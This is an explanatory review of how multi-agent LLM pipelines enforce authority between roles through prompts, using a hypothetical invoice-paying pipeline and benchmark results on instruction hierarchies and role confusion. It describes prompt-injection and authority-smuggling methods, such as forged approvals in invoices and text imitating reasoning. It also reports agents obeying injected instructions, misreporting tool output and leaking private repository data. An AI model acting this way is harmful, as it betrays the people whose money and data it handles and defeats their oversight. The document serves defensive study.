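# Authority boundaries between roles in multi-agent LLM pipelines: how prompts enforce them and how they leak

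## Roles, authority and the path of a message through a pipeline

A multi-agent pipeline divides one job among several calls to a large language model (LLM), a program that continues a stretch of text. One call may plan the work, another gather material, another check the result and another carry it out. Developers loosely call these parts agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses the word for a model that works in a loop, planning a step, acting through whatever tools it has and observing the outcome before starting again. Ordinary software called the harness runs this loop. It builds the input for each model call, passes messages between agents and runs the tools.

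Each agent has a role, and developers define most of what that role may do in ordinary prose in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation in the model's input. They might write that a planner assigns work to the other agents, or that nothing goes out until a checker has approved it. With such instructions, developers try to distribute authority, which is the standing to direct what an agent does rather than only inform it. An authority boundary is a rule that text from one role may inform another role but may not direct it, or may direct it only within a stated scope.

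Such a boundary is vulnerable because the developer writes it as text, and the model receives it through the same input as the text it should hold back. A web page that an agent opens can contain a sentence worded exactly like an order from the planner. Whether the agent acts on that sentence depends partly on the model's training and partly on how the harness delivered the page.

### A pipeline that pays invoices

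A hypothetical company pays its suppliers through four agents. The supervisor takes requests from employees and assigns the work. The researcher opens outside documents, such as invoices and suppliers' web pages, and reports on them. The reviewer compares each proposed payment with the researcher's report and approves or refuses it. The executor holds the credentials for the company's bank account and can send money. An employee asks the supervisor to pay this month's invoice from a printing-paper supplier, which leads to nine handoffs of text.

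| Hand-off | What passes | Room for an outsider's words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Employee to supervisor | The request | None |
| 2. Supervisor to researcher | The assignment | None |
| 3. Invoice to researcher | The full text of the document, as a tool result | All of it |
| 4. Researcher to supervisor | A report on the invoice | Quotation or paraphrase |
| 5. Supervisor to reviewer | The proposed payment, with the report | Quotation or paraphrase |
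| 6. Reviewer to supervisor | A verdict with reasons | Whatever the reasons repeat |
| 7. Supervisor to executor | The order to pay, with the verdict | Whatever the supervisor passes on |
| 8. Executor to bank tool | Account number, amount, payment reference | Values only |
| 9. Bank tool to executor | A receipt | The payment reference, if the invoice supplied it |

The harness has also given each of the four agents a system prompt, and together these prompts set out the company's rules. The researcher may use documents as information, but no agent may take instructions from them. The researcher may give information to the supervisor and, through it, to the reviewer. The supervisor may instruct the researcher freely, but may order the executor to make a payment only after the reviewer has approved that payment. The reviewer may approve or reject the payment, but may not change the payee or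 the amount.

The attacker controls one document, the invoice, and can write anything in it, including text too small or too pale for a human reader to notice. He cannot change the system prompts, the harness's code or the model's weights (the numbers set by training), and he has neither the employee's login nor the bank credentials. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) assumes a more versatile attacker, who may also write the user's prompt or plant records in an agent's memory, but who still acts only through inputs and cannot tamper with training or code. The paper also allows that an attacker may know a good deal, including the system prompt of an open-source deployment. An attacker who knows how the reviewer words its approvals can copy that wording into an invoice, but he still cannot make the reviewer send it.

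All four agents belong to one company, which can rewrite any of them. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, and distinguish it from settings where agents from several organisations interact under shared rules, or on the open internet with no central authority. Singular governance is the easiest case to defend, so a boundary that fails here is unlikely to hold between agents with different owners.

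### How a role label reaches the model

Developers send messages to a chat model as a list. The first edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave, gives each message content, a required role (platform, developer, user, assistant or tool) and an optional recipient (OpenAI, 2024).

The model receives that list as a single sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words converted to numbers. A chat template, a short formatting routine that comes with the model, produces this sequence. Details differ between models, but for each message the template typically writes a special opening marker, the name of the role, a marker that ends this heading, the content, and a closing marker. After the last message, it writes the opening of an assistant message, which the model then completes. The 2024 text of the *Model Spec* includes a short example of a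 line of code sent from the assistant to a Python tool, with markers around the sender, the recipient and the code.

Under that scheme the application always sets the role, while the model generates the content. So if the harness has no bugs, someone who writes an invoice cannot choose the label above their text, which arrives as tool output. This guarantee is real but narrow, because it covers what the row contains and not what the model does with it. When an LLM computes the next token, it can draw on the earlier tokens in the row, whatever their label. The label affects the result as other words do, through associations learned in training. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, call role labels "conventions, not architectural separation", which seems right.

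Siu and colleagues have a compact notation that brings out the same point. At step *t* the agent draws its action *a*ₜ from the model *f*:

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

Here *p* is the user's prompt, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of earlier actions and their results, and Mₜ is the agent's memory, which in this notation includes the system prompt. Siu and colleagues need three more things to decide whether *a*ₜ was permissible: the state of the environment, the set of sources the system has authenticated, and a graph of which source may access or influence which. None of the three is an input to *f*. A developer can describe the permissions in the system prompt, but the description is then just more text in Mₜ.

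OpenAI's five message roles don't include "reviewer" or "researcher". When a pipeline passes a reviewer's verdict to another agent, the harness has to assign it one of those five roles, and the choice affects how much weight the receiving agent should give the verdict.

### What crosses between agents

Some developers keep all the roles in one shared context. The harness asks the same model to continue a single growing transcript, sometimes as the researcher and sometimes as the reviewer. The invoice stays in the transcript, so every role reads it in full, including the executor. The role names are often plain text with no template marker behind them, so an attacker can type "Reviewer:" at the start of a line as easily as the harness can. Nothing is filtered between roles, and the only separation available is a system prompt instruction asking one role to disregard what another has read.

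Separate model calls that pass free text do better because each agent has its own system prompt and context, and the supervisor sees the researcher's report instead of the invoice. A good summary may omit an instruction embedded in the invoice. But any sentence in the invoice can still reach the supervisor, either as a quotation or as an apparent finding, such as "the supplier requires payment to a new account before review." The paraphrase is arguably worse, because it arrives in the researcher's words and without its provenance, the record of where the text first entered the system. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, warn that sub-agents may also come with hidden prompts, separate memories and independent credentials, and that authority can drift among them.

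The most restrictive arrangement uses separate calls that pass typed fields. The harness accepts only a supplier number from the company's own register, an amount, a currency, a due date, and a yes or no, so no field can hold an order to skip the review. A field with *n* permitted values carries at most log₂ *n* bits. The reviewer's verdict therefore carries at most one bit, and a choice among 200 registered suppliers carries fewer than eight, while a text field that takes 500 letters and spaces can carry more than 2,000 bits.

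Typed fields keep out instructions but can still carry false data, and even a few bits can do a lot of harm. If the invoice states a false amount, the researcher may copy it faithfully, and the reviewer's one-bit approval then releases the money. The developer also has to avoid adding free-text fields, since a single optional "notes" box would let instructions back in. Hand-off 8 in the table is typed even when the rest of the pipeline uses prose, because the bank's interface accepts only certain values. It is still unsafe, because an account number is a valid value whoever owns the account.

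### The instruction hierarchy and the developers' published rules

If a role label has no authority by itself, something else must supply it, usually an instruction hierarchy, which ranks roles to settle whose instruction prevails when two conflict. Eric Wallace and colleagues formalised this hierarchy in 2024. In a passage quoted by Serpa and colleagues, they objected that LLMs often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from users and third parties. Their method ranks the system prompt above the user, and the user above content from tools and documents, and trains models on examples in which these sources conflict.

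A ranking of roles only settles conflicts between instructions, and much injected text conflicts with nothing. Suppose an invoice contains an instruction to send a copy of the receipt to an outside address. If no higher-ranked role has forbidden this, an agent following only the ranking could comply, because even the lowest rank has some authority. Developers therefore also need a stronger rule that some text has no authority at all.

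OpenAI's Model Spec included both a ranking of roles and a rule for untrusted data from the start. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 edition, gives the ranking as platform, developer, user, tool. It also quotes the rule, which by default treats tool outputs, attached files and quoted passages as untrusted data, so the model should take any instructions in them as information, not orders. The 2024 edition already called the ranking the chain of command, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still presents it as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. The levels have changed, however. The Wikipedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* lists root rules that nobody can override, then system, developer and user instructions, and finally guidelines, which are defaults that can be overridden implicitly. Tools and other agents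 have no level of their own, so the authority of a message from another agent seems to depend on the role under which the harness delivers it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is more explicit about agents. It uses "principals" for those whose instructions the model Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and users. Tool results, search results and documents are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat instructions inside them as information. A party's status depends on its role in the conversation, whatever kind of entity it is, so a Claude that directs subagents acts as their operator or user. Authority therefore passes down the pipeline, and whatever the subagents send back is conversational input.

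This fits hand-offs 2 and 4 of the payments pipeline, where the supervisor may direct the researcher but must treat the researcher's report as information. It fits the reviewer less well, because the reviewer's verdict is supposed to constrain the executor. Under Anthropic's scheme, the verdict returns to the supervisor as information, and the supervisor then instructs the executor as its principal. The executor therefore has only the supervisor's word that an approval took place. If the supervisor mistook a line in the researcher's report for an approval, it could pass that mistake to the executor through the proper channel. Anthropic acknowledges that roles in such systems can be ambiguous and expects to publish more detailed guidance.

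Under one of Anthropic's rules, if a user's message contains unverified text presented as coming from the operator, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's trust. If the text would only make Claude more cautious, Claude can simply follow it, because it would accept the same request from a user. This rule carries over well to payments, since a forged order to stop a payment usually costs less than a forged order to make one, though an attacker may want to stop a payment to starve a supplier of cash.

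All of this describes intended behaviour, and how far the models follow it has to be measured. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the company is training its models to align with the document's principles, and Anthropic warns that Claude's conduct may fall short of its constitution.

### Injection, smuggling, leakage and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content the model should treat as data. Serpa and colleagues follow the common division by channel. In direct injection, the attacker writes the user's message. In 2023, for example, a customer told a car dealership's sales bot to agree with anything he said and got it to accept one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the instruction in something the model will later retrieve, such as the invoice.

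Siu and colleagues object to definitions of indirect injection based only on the presence of a prompt inside data. An honest invoice is a request to pay, and the employee wants the company to act on it. A filter that blocked every imperative in every document would block the company's business. Siu and colleagues reserve the term for cases where the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. This definition describes the harm better but is harder to apply, because someone must establish which input caused the action. The harness's log shows what the model read but not which input caused the action, and Siu and colleagues accept that one can only infer this from the workings of the neural network.

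Authority smuggling is narrower than prompt injection. It occurs when low-authority text gains the power to direct an agent by claiming a higher role, imitating one or receiving one from the software. The attacker may write in the invoice that the finance director has already approved it, or format a paragraph to look like the reviewer's verdict. Even if the attacker does neither, the harness may paste the researcher's report, including the invoice text, into the supervisor's order to the executor, which gives that text the supervisor's authority. An injection can also work without smuggling if a request that claims no authority is enough.

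Cross-role instruction leakage is the broadest of these terms. It occurs when an instruction from one role changes the behavior of another role that the first has no authority to direct, whether or not an attacker is involved. Suppose the paper firm's invoice is honest, but the researcher ends its report by remarking that the payment needs no further review, and the supervisor skips the reviewer. The company has then paid the invoice without its own review, even though nobody attacked the pipeline.

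Computer security calls what happens at the end of the pipeline the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks a permission induces a component that has it to use it on their behalf. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 using the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable form. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. No permission check failed, because the compiler had permission to write there.

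The executor is such a component. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of Hardy's problem, in which a system acts on content from a tool as if it had the human user's authority. They recommend keeping two separate records. A delegation graph shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and a provenance graph shows where content came from and where it can flow. In the payments pipeline, the delegation may be entirely valid, since the employee asked for the payment, the supervisor ordered it, and the executor is entitled to make it. A check on credentials alone would approve the payment, because only the provenance graph shows that the account number came from a stranger's document. Surapani and colleagues use this distinction to organise a review of 89 sources and did not test it in an experiment, but it does explain why a valid login is weak evidence that an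 action is legitimate. Their hierarchy also begins with the human user, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic generally rank the developer's instructions above the user's. The two orders need not conflict, because the first traces on whose behalf an action happens and the second decides whose instructions take precedence.

Serpa and colleagues list a real case from 2025 in which a developer asked an AI assistant to look through the open issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One issue contained planted instructions, and the assistant published data from the developer's private repository. The assistant had permission to read that data, but the person who wrote the issue did not.

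### Disclosure of a system prompt is a separate failure

People also use "leak" for the disclosure of a system prompt, and much of the published evidence concerns this kind of leak. Serpa and colleagues put a random 16-character code in the system prompt of each of 363 models and told the models never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then tried to persuade the models to disclose the code, and obtained it from 296. Of the remaining 67, 50 were still pending and the researchers had discarded 17, so the study does not show which models, if any, would have resisted. A model also counted as captured after a single success, and a meaningless code may be a poor substitute for a password or a customer's file.

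Each capture shows a user's request prevailing over a system instruction at least once, and in that sense it is evidence about the hierarchy. But the captures leaked information rather than authority. Someone who extracts the reviewer's prompt from the payments pipeline learns the company's rules without moving any money, and an attacker can divert a payment with an invoice without having seen any prompt. Reading the prompt can still help an attacker write a more convincing forgery, but the remedies differ. Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep secrets out of system prompts, which makes disclosure much less harmful. A company cannot keep authority out of the pipeline in the same way, because some message has to be able to make the executor pay.

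## How far models obey role labels when instructions conflict

Instructions from different roles can conflict without any attacker. In the payments pipeline, the executor's system prompt might require all payments to go out in euros, while the employee has asked for dollars and a note saved last month specifies sterling. Under the instruction hierarchy, the executor should pay in euros because the system prompt outranks the other two. How often models follow the hierarchy also matters for security. If they regularly follow an honest message from a lower role over the system prompt, an attacker may be able to override the prompt without forging anything.

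### System messages against user messages

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested simple conflicts of this kind. They combined 100 ordinary writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of requirements that no reply can satisfy together, such as at least ten sentences and fewer than five. They put one requirement in the system message and the other in the user's message, next to the task. They also tested each pair with the positions swapped, for a total of 1,200 test cases, and used a program to check which requirement each reply met.

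The six models, all now old, met a single requirement in 75 to 91% of replies. When two requirements conflicted, the average share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 9.6% for a Qwen model to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. The larger GPT-4o did slightly worse, at 40.8%. Adding a sentence to the system message saying that the model must always follow the constraint raised GPT-4o's share to 64% on short prompts, but only to 41% on longer, more realistic versions of the same prompts.

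When Geng and colleagues put both conflicting requirements in the user's message and gave neither priority, the models also strongly favoured some types of requirement over others. A model that tends to write in English may therefore appear to obey the system message when it specifies English and to disobey it when it specifies French.

These rates show that models fail to follow the system message, but not why. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Position, Role or Label?* that two sources usually differ in position, chat role and label, and any of these differences could determine which one the model follows. In *Control Illusion*, the system message came first and the user's competing requirement came later, beside the task. A model that followed the last instruction it read would score as badly as one that ignored system messages.

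In a revised version of *Control Illusion*, which Laddha and colleagues cite, a phrase such as "CEO requires" inside a single user message influenced models more than the system role did. The phrase has no technical authority, and anyone who can write in the user's message can type it.

Most other benchmarks have the same problem. IHEval, which Zhihan Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, tests 13 models and covers system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool outputs, a wider range of sources than *Control Illusion*. But each source still appears in its usual position with its usual wording, so both vary together with the role label.

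### Separating position, role and label

Laddha and colleagues built a benchmark called WhoWins that keeps the text of each instruction fixed and changes only how it reaches the model. Each of its 1,080 scenarios has a task and up to five mutually exclusive instructions. They concern which tool to call first, where to write a file, how to format an answer, in which order to run three steps, or whether to refuse an action. Code scores every reply, rather than a second language model.

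The study covered 14 open-weight models. Twelve are from Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families and were each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. The other two are OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which always reason. These 26 configurations produced 1,887,356 scored replies.

In one trial, the model has to write the response body of a web service's accounts page. The five instructions conflict on how to spell the field names.

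| Source of the instruction | Chat role | Spelling it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator's policy | System | accountId |
| Repository configuration | System (same message) | AccountId |
| User's request | User | account-id |
| Result from a configuration tool | Tool | ACCOUNT_ID |
| Note saved from an earlier session | User, with a label line | account_id |

The task itself came between the tool result and the saved note. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, called the configuration tool again and then wrote its field names in capitals, as the tool result instructed. The tool result had the lowest rank of the five under the usual hierarchy, and it was neither first nor last in the original input. But the repeated call returned the same line, so the tool's instruction was the most recent one the model had read when it wrote its answer. Recency fits how Qwen 3 behaved elsewhere, though one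 trial can't establish that it was the reason.

Position had a large effect throughout, and its direction depended on whether the two instructions shared a message. When the user's line and the saved note were in one message, models followed whichever came first in 72 to 95% of decided replies, meaning replies that followed exactly one of the competing instructions. When the same two lines were in separate messages, that share was only 23 to 63%. The share was higher in the single-message layout in all 26 configurations, by 20 to 61 percentage points. The first line also had the advantage inside the system message, where models followed the second of two policies 11 to 36% of the time.

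The way text is divided into messages can affect which instructions a model follows, though developers seldom consider this. If the supervisor in the payments pipeline pastes the researcher's report at the top of a message and adds its own instruction underneath, the model receiving the message may favor instructions in the report over the supervisor's. Putting the supervisor's instruction in a separate, later message could reverse this. The effect varies enough between models that it should be tested before anyone relies on it.

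The three families differ a good deal:

| Measure, as a share of decided replies | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First of two lines wins, same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two lines wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| User's line beats a tool result, both orders | 53–73% | 60–79% | 69–77% |
| Operator's line, sent first, beats a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
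| Change when the operator's line moves from a labelled user message to the real system message (tool and file tasks only) | −6 to −49 points | −9 to −30 points | −11 to −14 points |

When a later instruction conflicted with an operator's policy at the start of the conversation, Qwen 3 models almost always followed the later instruction. The gpt-oss models followed the policy in most conflicts, which matches OpenAI's training of those models to prioritize system messages, then developer messages, then user messages. (On gpt-oss, the operator's policy goes in the developer message because the system message holds only housekeeping information.) The two families also differ in chat format and the software that ran them, so training may not be the whole explanation.

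The gpt-oss figures depend on which replies count, because those models often asked a question when they could have acted, and such replies aren't classed as decided. Across all usable replies, gpt-oss-120b followed the operator's instruction 51% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 35%. These lower figures probably understate how well the models behave, since a clarifying question is usually a good outcome for a payment. Users still can't generally count on a warning, because at most 2.9% of decided replies mentioned the conflict or hedged, according to Laddha and colleagues' keyword search. An agent further down the pipeline would therefore rarely receive any sign that an earlier agent had dropped an instruction.

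### When the system message makes a policy weaker

The last row of the table shows the most surprising result. Laddha and colleagues put the operator's policy, under a heading that identified it as such, in either the system message or an ordinary user message. Both versions came before the competing instruction. If the system role added authority, models should have followed the policy more often when it was in the system message. In tasks that required a tool call or a file write, they followed it less often in all 26 configurations. For the smallest Qwen 3 model, the rate was 49 points lower.

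The drop may come from where the policy sits relative to the tool definitions, rather than from the role itself. The chat templates of all three families put those definitions in the system or developer turn, so the policy sits beside them in one version and after them in the other. Formatting tasks, which offer no task tools, showed no reliable drop in any configuration. On gpt-oss, the real role helped by 11 to 14 points on formatting tasks and by 19 to 26 points on ordering and refusal tasks. Laddha and colleagues noticed the pattern for tool and file tasks in one half of their scenarios and then checked it on the other half, where it held up well.

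Whatever its cause, this problem could affect the executor in the payments pipeline. The executor's job consists of tool calls, and the rule that it may pay only after an approval is in the system prompt with the bank tool's definition. This is a reason to test where the rule works best and repeat it there, while keeping it in the system prompt.

Sending the policy after the competing instruction helped where the software allowed it. gpt-oss followed the policy in 88% of decided replies when it came last in a developer message, against 54 to 63% for the same labelled text in a user message, so the role clearly had an effect. On Qwen 3, the later position added 20 to 48 points, but the operator still won a majority in only three of ten configurations. Qwen 3.5's template rejects a system message anywhere but at the start. A later position also helps an injected instruction as much as it helps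 a policy, and in most pipelines outside documents arrive after the system prompt.

Most of the instructions in WhoWins are a single line, but real system prompts are longer. For 50 scenarios, Laddha and colleagues embedded each instruction in realistic text, including an operator's prompt of about 200 words. Even in the gpt-oss family, which had respected the developer message best, this lowered the operator's share of wins, from 76% to 46% on gpt-oss-20b and from 85% to 70% on gpt-oss-120b. On Qwen, the share moved in both directions.

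### Three instructions at once

Agents in a pipeline may face three or more conflicting instructions, and results for pairs don't settle what happens then. Laddha and colleagues give a small counterexample. Suppose that on each run a model behaves as if it ranked three instructions, A, B and C, and followed the highest one present. Two hypothetical models produce these rankings with different frequencies:

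| Ranking | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B, then C | 50% | 20% |
| B, then A, then C | 20% | 50% |
| C, then B, then A | 30% | 0% |
| C, then A, then B | 0% | 30% |

Both models follow instruction A over B in half of runs, and follow each of them over C in 70%. Tests of two instructions at a time therefore can't distinguish the models, however many are run. But when all three instructions compete, model 1 follows A in half of runs and model 2 in only a fifth. A developer who has tested the system prompt against the employee, and the employee against the invoice, still has to test all three together.

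Laddha and colleagues could partly predict how real models handled larger conflicts from how the models handled conflicts between two instructions. Their first forecast from the paired results used only the order of the instructions, and their second also used whether each came before or after the task. The second forecast was better in every configuration. An instruction placed after the task had an extra advantage, especially on Qwen 3, perhaps because it reads as a correction.

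### Proprietary models and instructions in tool output

Laddha and colleagues tested no proprietary models. The percentages above may not apply to such models, because the companies that host them add system prompts and input handling that outsiders cannot see. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and xAI, but it doesn't vary position and role separately. All three researchers work at HiddenLayer, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem.

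They ran 32 configurations five times each on 2,323 conflicts. Some configurations were the same model at different reasoning settings. In 499 of the conflicts, the user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In the other 1,824, a tool returns content containing an unauthorised instruction, usually a harmless one such as a request to reply in another language. Many of those instructions don't prevent the model from completing the user's task, so the test also covers unauthorised text that contradicts nothing.

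Overall compliance with the higher role ranged from 32.9% to 97.8% across models. The average was 84.6% when system prompts conflicted with user messages and 69.6% when user messages conflicted with tool output. Models that did well on one type of conflict tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.83), with some large exceptions. Grok 4.20 with reasoning scored 92.7% on the first and 61.2% on the second, and Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4% and 5.4%. A model chosen because it sticks to its system prompt in conversation could therefore be a poor choice for a researcher agent, whose job is to read documents.

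Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction in tool output in all five runs. On that part of the benchmark, proprietary models averaged 79.3% and open-weight models 55.5%. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT 5.4, although the researchers used GPT 5.6 as a judge, so current averages may be higher. The tool outputs present their instructions in only four fixed ways, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who adapts.

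Compliance also depended on what the injected instruction asked for:

- Instructions to change the format or language of the reply succeeded about half the time (average compliance 49.8%).
- Instructions to misrepresent what the tool had returned succeeded slightly more often than not (45.4%).
- Models did better at refusing to disclose information (80.3%), to take an unauthorised action (77.7%), or to change the target or details of an authorised one (76.7%).

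For the payments pipeline, the second figure is arguably the most worrying. A researcher that won't attempt a bank transaction may still follow an instruction in the invoice to report it falsely, and the reviewer and executor then act correctly on a false report. The third group is also worrying because it includes changing the account on a legitimate payment, where a failure rate near one in four would be ruinous.

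A detailed warning about tool output in the system prompt raised average compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%. The effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 with reasoning and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both had compliance of about 31% without a warning, but with the detailed one Grok reached 88.9% and Nova 35.2%. Compliance fell when the injected text contained formatting that made it appear to be outside the tool's output.

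Averages were above 96% on control scenarios without conflict, so inability to do the tasks doesn't explain most of these failures. Refusal to work doesn't explain most of the passes either. In a sample of 10,000 passes on the tool-output scenarios, the judge rated 79% as fully completing the user's task and another 17% as substantially completing it.

### Pipelines with more ranks than roles

McCauley and colleagues note that a tool's output can have authority if a higher-ranked policy delegates it, as when a system prompt tells the agent to obey an authenticated permission checker. The company's reviewer is such a checker. If the harness delivers the reviewer's verdict to the executor as a tool result, the executor must obey it but treat the bank's receipt, also a tool result, as information. A ranking of chat roles cannot distinguish between the two because both have the same role.

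*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Jingyu Zhang and colleagues, 2026), usually known as ManyIH, tested 13 models on prompts that tag each instruction with its privilege level, using as many as 12 levels. With such tags, a harness could rank the reviewer above the supervisor and the supervisor above the researcher's report, whatever chat role carried each message. Laddha and colleagues report that more reasoning effort raised accuracy for some of the models.

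WhoWins includes a simpler version of the same idea. The system message states that lower priority numbers take precedence, and two conflicting instructions then arrive as user messages, each with a number from 1 to 6. The smallest Qwen models did little better than chance. Reasoning helped most of the larger ones, and raised Qwen3.5-122B's compliance from 76% to 95%, counting only replies that followed one of the two instructions. Qwen3.5-27B did best, at 98.5%, but its score fell to 87% when replies that followed neither instruction counted as failures. On this stricter count, the data rule out 95% compliance for each of the 26 configurations, even with only two competing instructions and an explicit rule.

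A model that obeys role labels in 95% of conflicts would still follow the wrong instruction in one of every 20. Tags also have the same weakness as plain-text role names, because an invoice can contain them unless the harness strips them out.

### What a role prompt does to competence

A role prompt is also supposed to make an agent good at its role, or at least keep it within that role. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (Sarapat, Ruangtanusak et al., 2026) tested whether role prompts keep models within the abilities of their roles. The study assembled 1,568 multiple-choice exam questions at four levels, from elementary school to the British A-level, and told three small open-weight models to answer in roles ranging from kindergartener to university teacher. If the role controlled ability, the models should have failed the harder questions when given the younger roles.

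The models mostly did not limit their answers to what the assigned role would know. When the prompt only named the role, overall accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of their accuracy with no role. They still answered 81 to 90% of questions above the role's level correctly. Their style did change, and a judge model gave it average scores of 1.2 to 1.5 out of 2 for sounding like the role.

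Stricter prompts worked for some models. When Sarapat and colleagues told the models to answer "idk" to anything beyond the role's level, accuracy on those questions fell from 84% to 37% for Gemma and from 90% to 43% for Qwen, but stayed at 80% for OLMo. Gemma's accuracy on questions its role should have managed also fell, from 91% to 79%. Writing the start of OLMo's answer for it lowered its accuracy on questions beyond the role's level to 25%, but its accuracy on suitable questions also fell, from 88% to 51%, which looks more like a general loss of accuracy than like playing a younger pupil.

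Many pipelines use one model as both author and reviewer, with a different system prompt for each. If a role prompt changes the model's voice but leaves its competence roughly the same, the reviewer has the same gaps in knowledge as the author. It may write a severe, professional review and still miss an error caused by one of those gaps. A sentence in an invoice that sways a researcher agent also has a fair chance of swaying a reviewer with the same weights.

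This is an inference, and the benchmark supports it only indirectly. Sarapat and colleagues measured whether a role could suppress ability, whereas a developer writes a reviewer prompt to direct ability towards finding faults. They also cite earlier work in which role prompts did change accuracy, depending on the model, task and wording. A second reading can still catch slips, and the payments company's reviewer needs no special expertise to notice that two amounts differ. But approval is weaker evidence when the reviewer shares the author's weights than when it is independent. Using a reviewer with different weights or adding a check in ordinary code would make the evidence stronger.

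The benchmark is more relevant to prompts that limit a role. A company might tell its researcher agent that it knows nothing about approvals and cannot issue them. The model will probably act as if it knows nothing about them, but it can still write a convincing approval if an invoice contains an instruction to write one.

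## Text that imitates a trusted role

The instructions in the conflicts described so far were not disguised. An attacker can also write text that looks as if it came from a role with more authority. For example, they might word part of an invoice like an employee's request, or like the private reasoning that many models write before they answer. The harness still labels the invoice as a tool result, so a model that relied only on labels would ignore the resemblance.

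Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model infers who is speaking from the role label and from other cues, including vocabulary, sentence structure, position and plain statements about the source, and that an outsider controls most of those other cues. When they disagree with the label, text that imitates a role can gain that role's authority. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. It can happen even if the harness labels everything correctly.

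A model could resist an injected instruction in two ways. It could represent the invoice as tool output and give its instructions no weight, however they are worded, which Ye and colleagues call role perception. Or it could recognise the instruction as similar to attacks from its training, which they call attack memorisation. Both produce good scores on familiar attacks, but only role perception should carry over to attacks with new wording. Refusal counts don't distinguish the two, so the researchers looked at what happens inside the models.

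### How a role probe works

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from these numbers. If a probe for roles is trained on real labelled conversations, it might learn to recognise only the style of the writing and not the role labels, because users' messages tend to look like questions and reasoning tends to look like analysis.

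Ye and colleagues therefore kept the text constant and changed only the chat template's role markers, which they call tags. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each up to 1,024 tokens long, and wrapped every passage in five different sets of tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. This gave 1,250 sequences for each model. They ran the model over all of them, discarded the hidden states of the tags and kept those of the words inside. Then, at each layer, they fitted a linear classifier to predict which tags surrounded a token. For a token with hidden state *h*, the classifier gives each role *r* the probability

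P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ)

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* for each role, and the denominator sums over all the roles. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the reasoning role "CoTness", after chain of thought, and the others "Userness", "Toolness" and so on. A token with high CoTness has a hidden state like that of web text inside reasoning tags. They use these probabilities to measure which role a model "perceives".

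Many templates put the reasoning inside the assistant's turn, ahead of the final answer, so a probe could label roles correctly just by detecting how far a token is from the reasoning tag. To prevent this, the researchers added filler of random length and shifted the text of the other roles to match. They also accepted a probe only if it identified roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

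The method has limits. The probe's probabilities must add up to one, so it has to assign every token to some role, even in text unlike its training data. A high score can also reflect formatting. On the paper's project page, Ye and colleagues add that a linear probe can separate the user and assistant roles in more models than it can separate the reasoning role. All of these roles are unusually easy to separate in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the source of most of the detailed results.

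### One conversation under three sets of tags

The researchers then took a short conversation about growing tomatoes, including gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, and measured the CoTness of that reasoning under three taggings.

| Tags | Average CoTness of the reasoning text | What the result rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct tags | 85% | That the probe works only on web text |
| No tags | 83% | That text needs the tag to register as reasoning |
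| User tags around everything | 85% | That a contrary tag is enough to cancel the style |

With correct tags, the user's words averaged only 3% CoTness and the assistant's answers 5%, so the probe does distinguish between roles. Surprisingly, it responded just as strongly to the reasoning text without tags, although it had learned only what tags do to hidden states. Reasoning-like writing apparently shifts the hidden states in the same direction as a reasoning tag. In the third test, where every word was officially the user's, the reasoning text scored 2% Userness.

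Ye and colleagues conclude that attackers need not break through the boundary between roles because "the boundary does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations. In a footnote, they make the weaker claim that tags and style have overlapping linear projections. One probe could pick up both even if they are separate features, and later parts of the model might still tell them apart.

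A larger test gave results similar to those from the single conversation about tomatoes. Ye and colleagues put all the text of 200 conversations in tool tags, as if it had come from a web page, and tested four open-weight models on it. Text written by users still scored 76 to 88% Userness, and its Toolness stayed below 20%. Assistant text scored 85 to 98% Assistantness.

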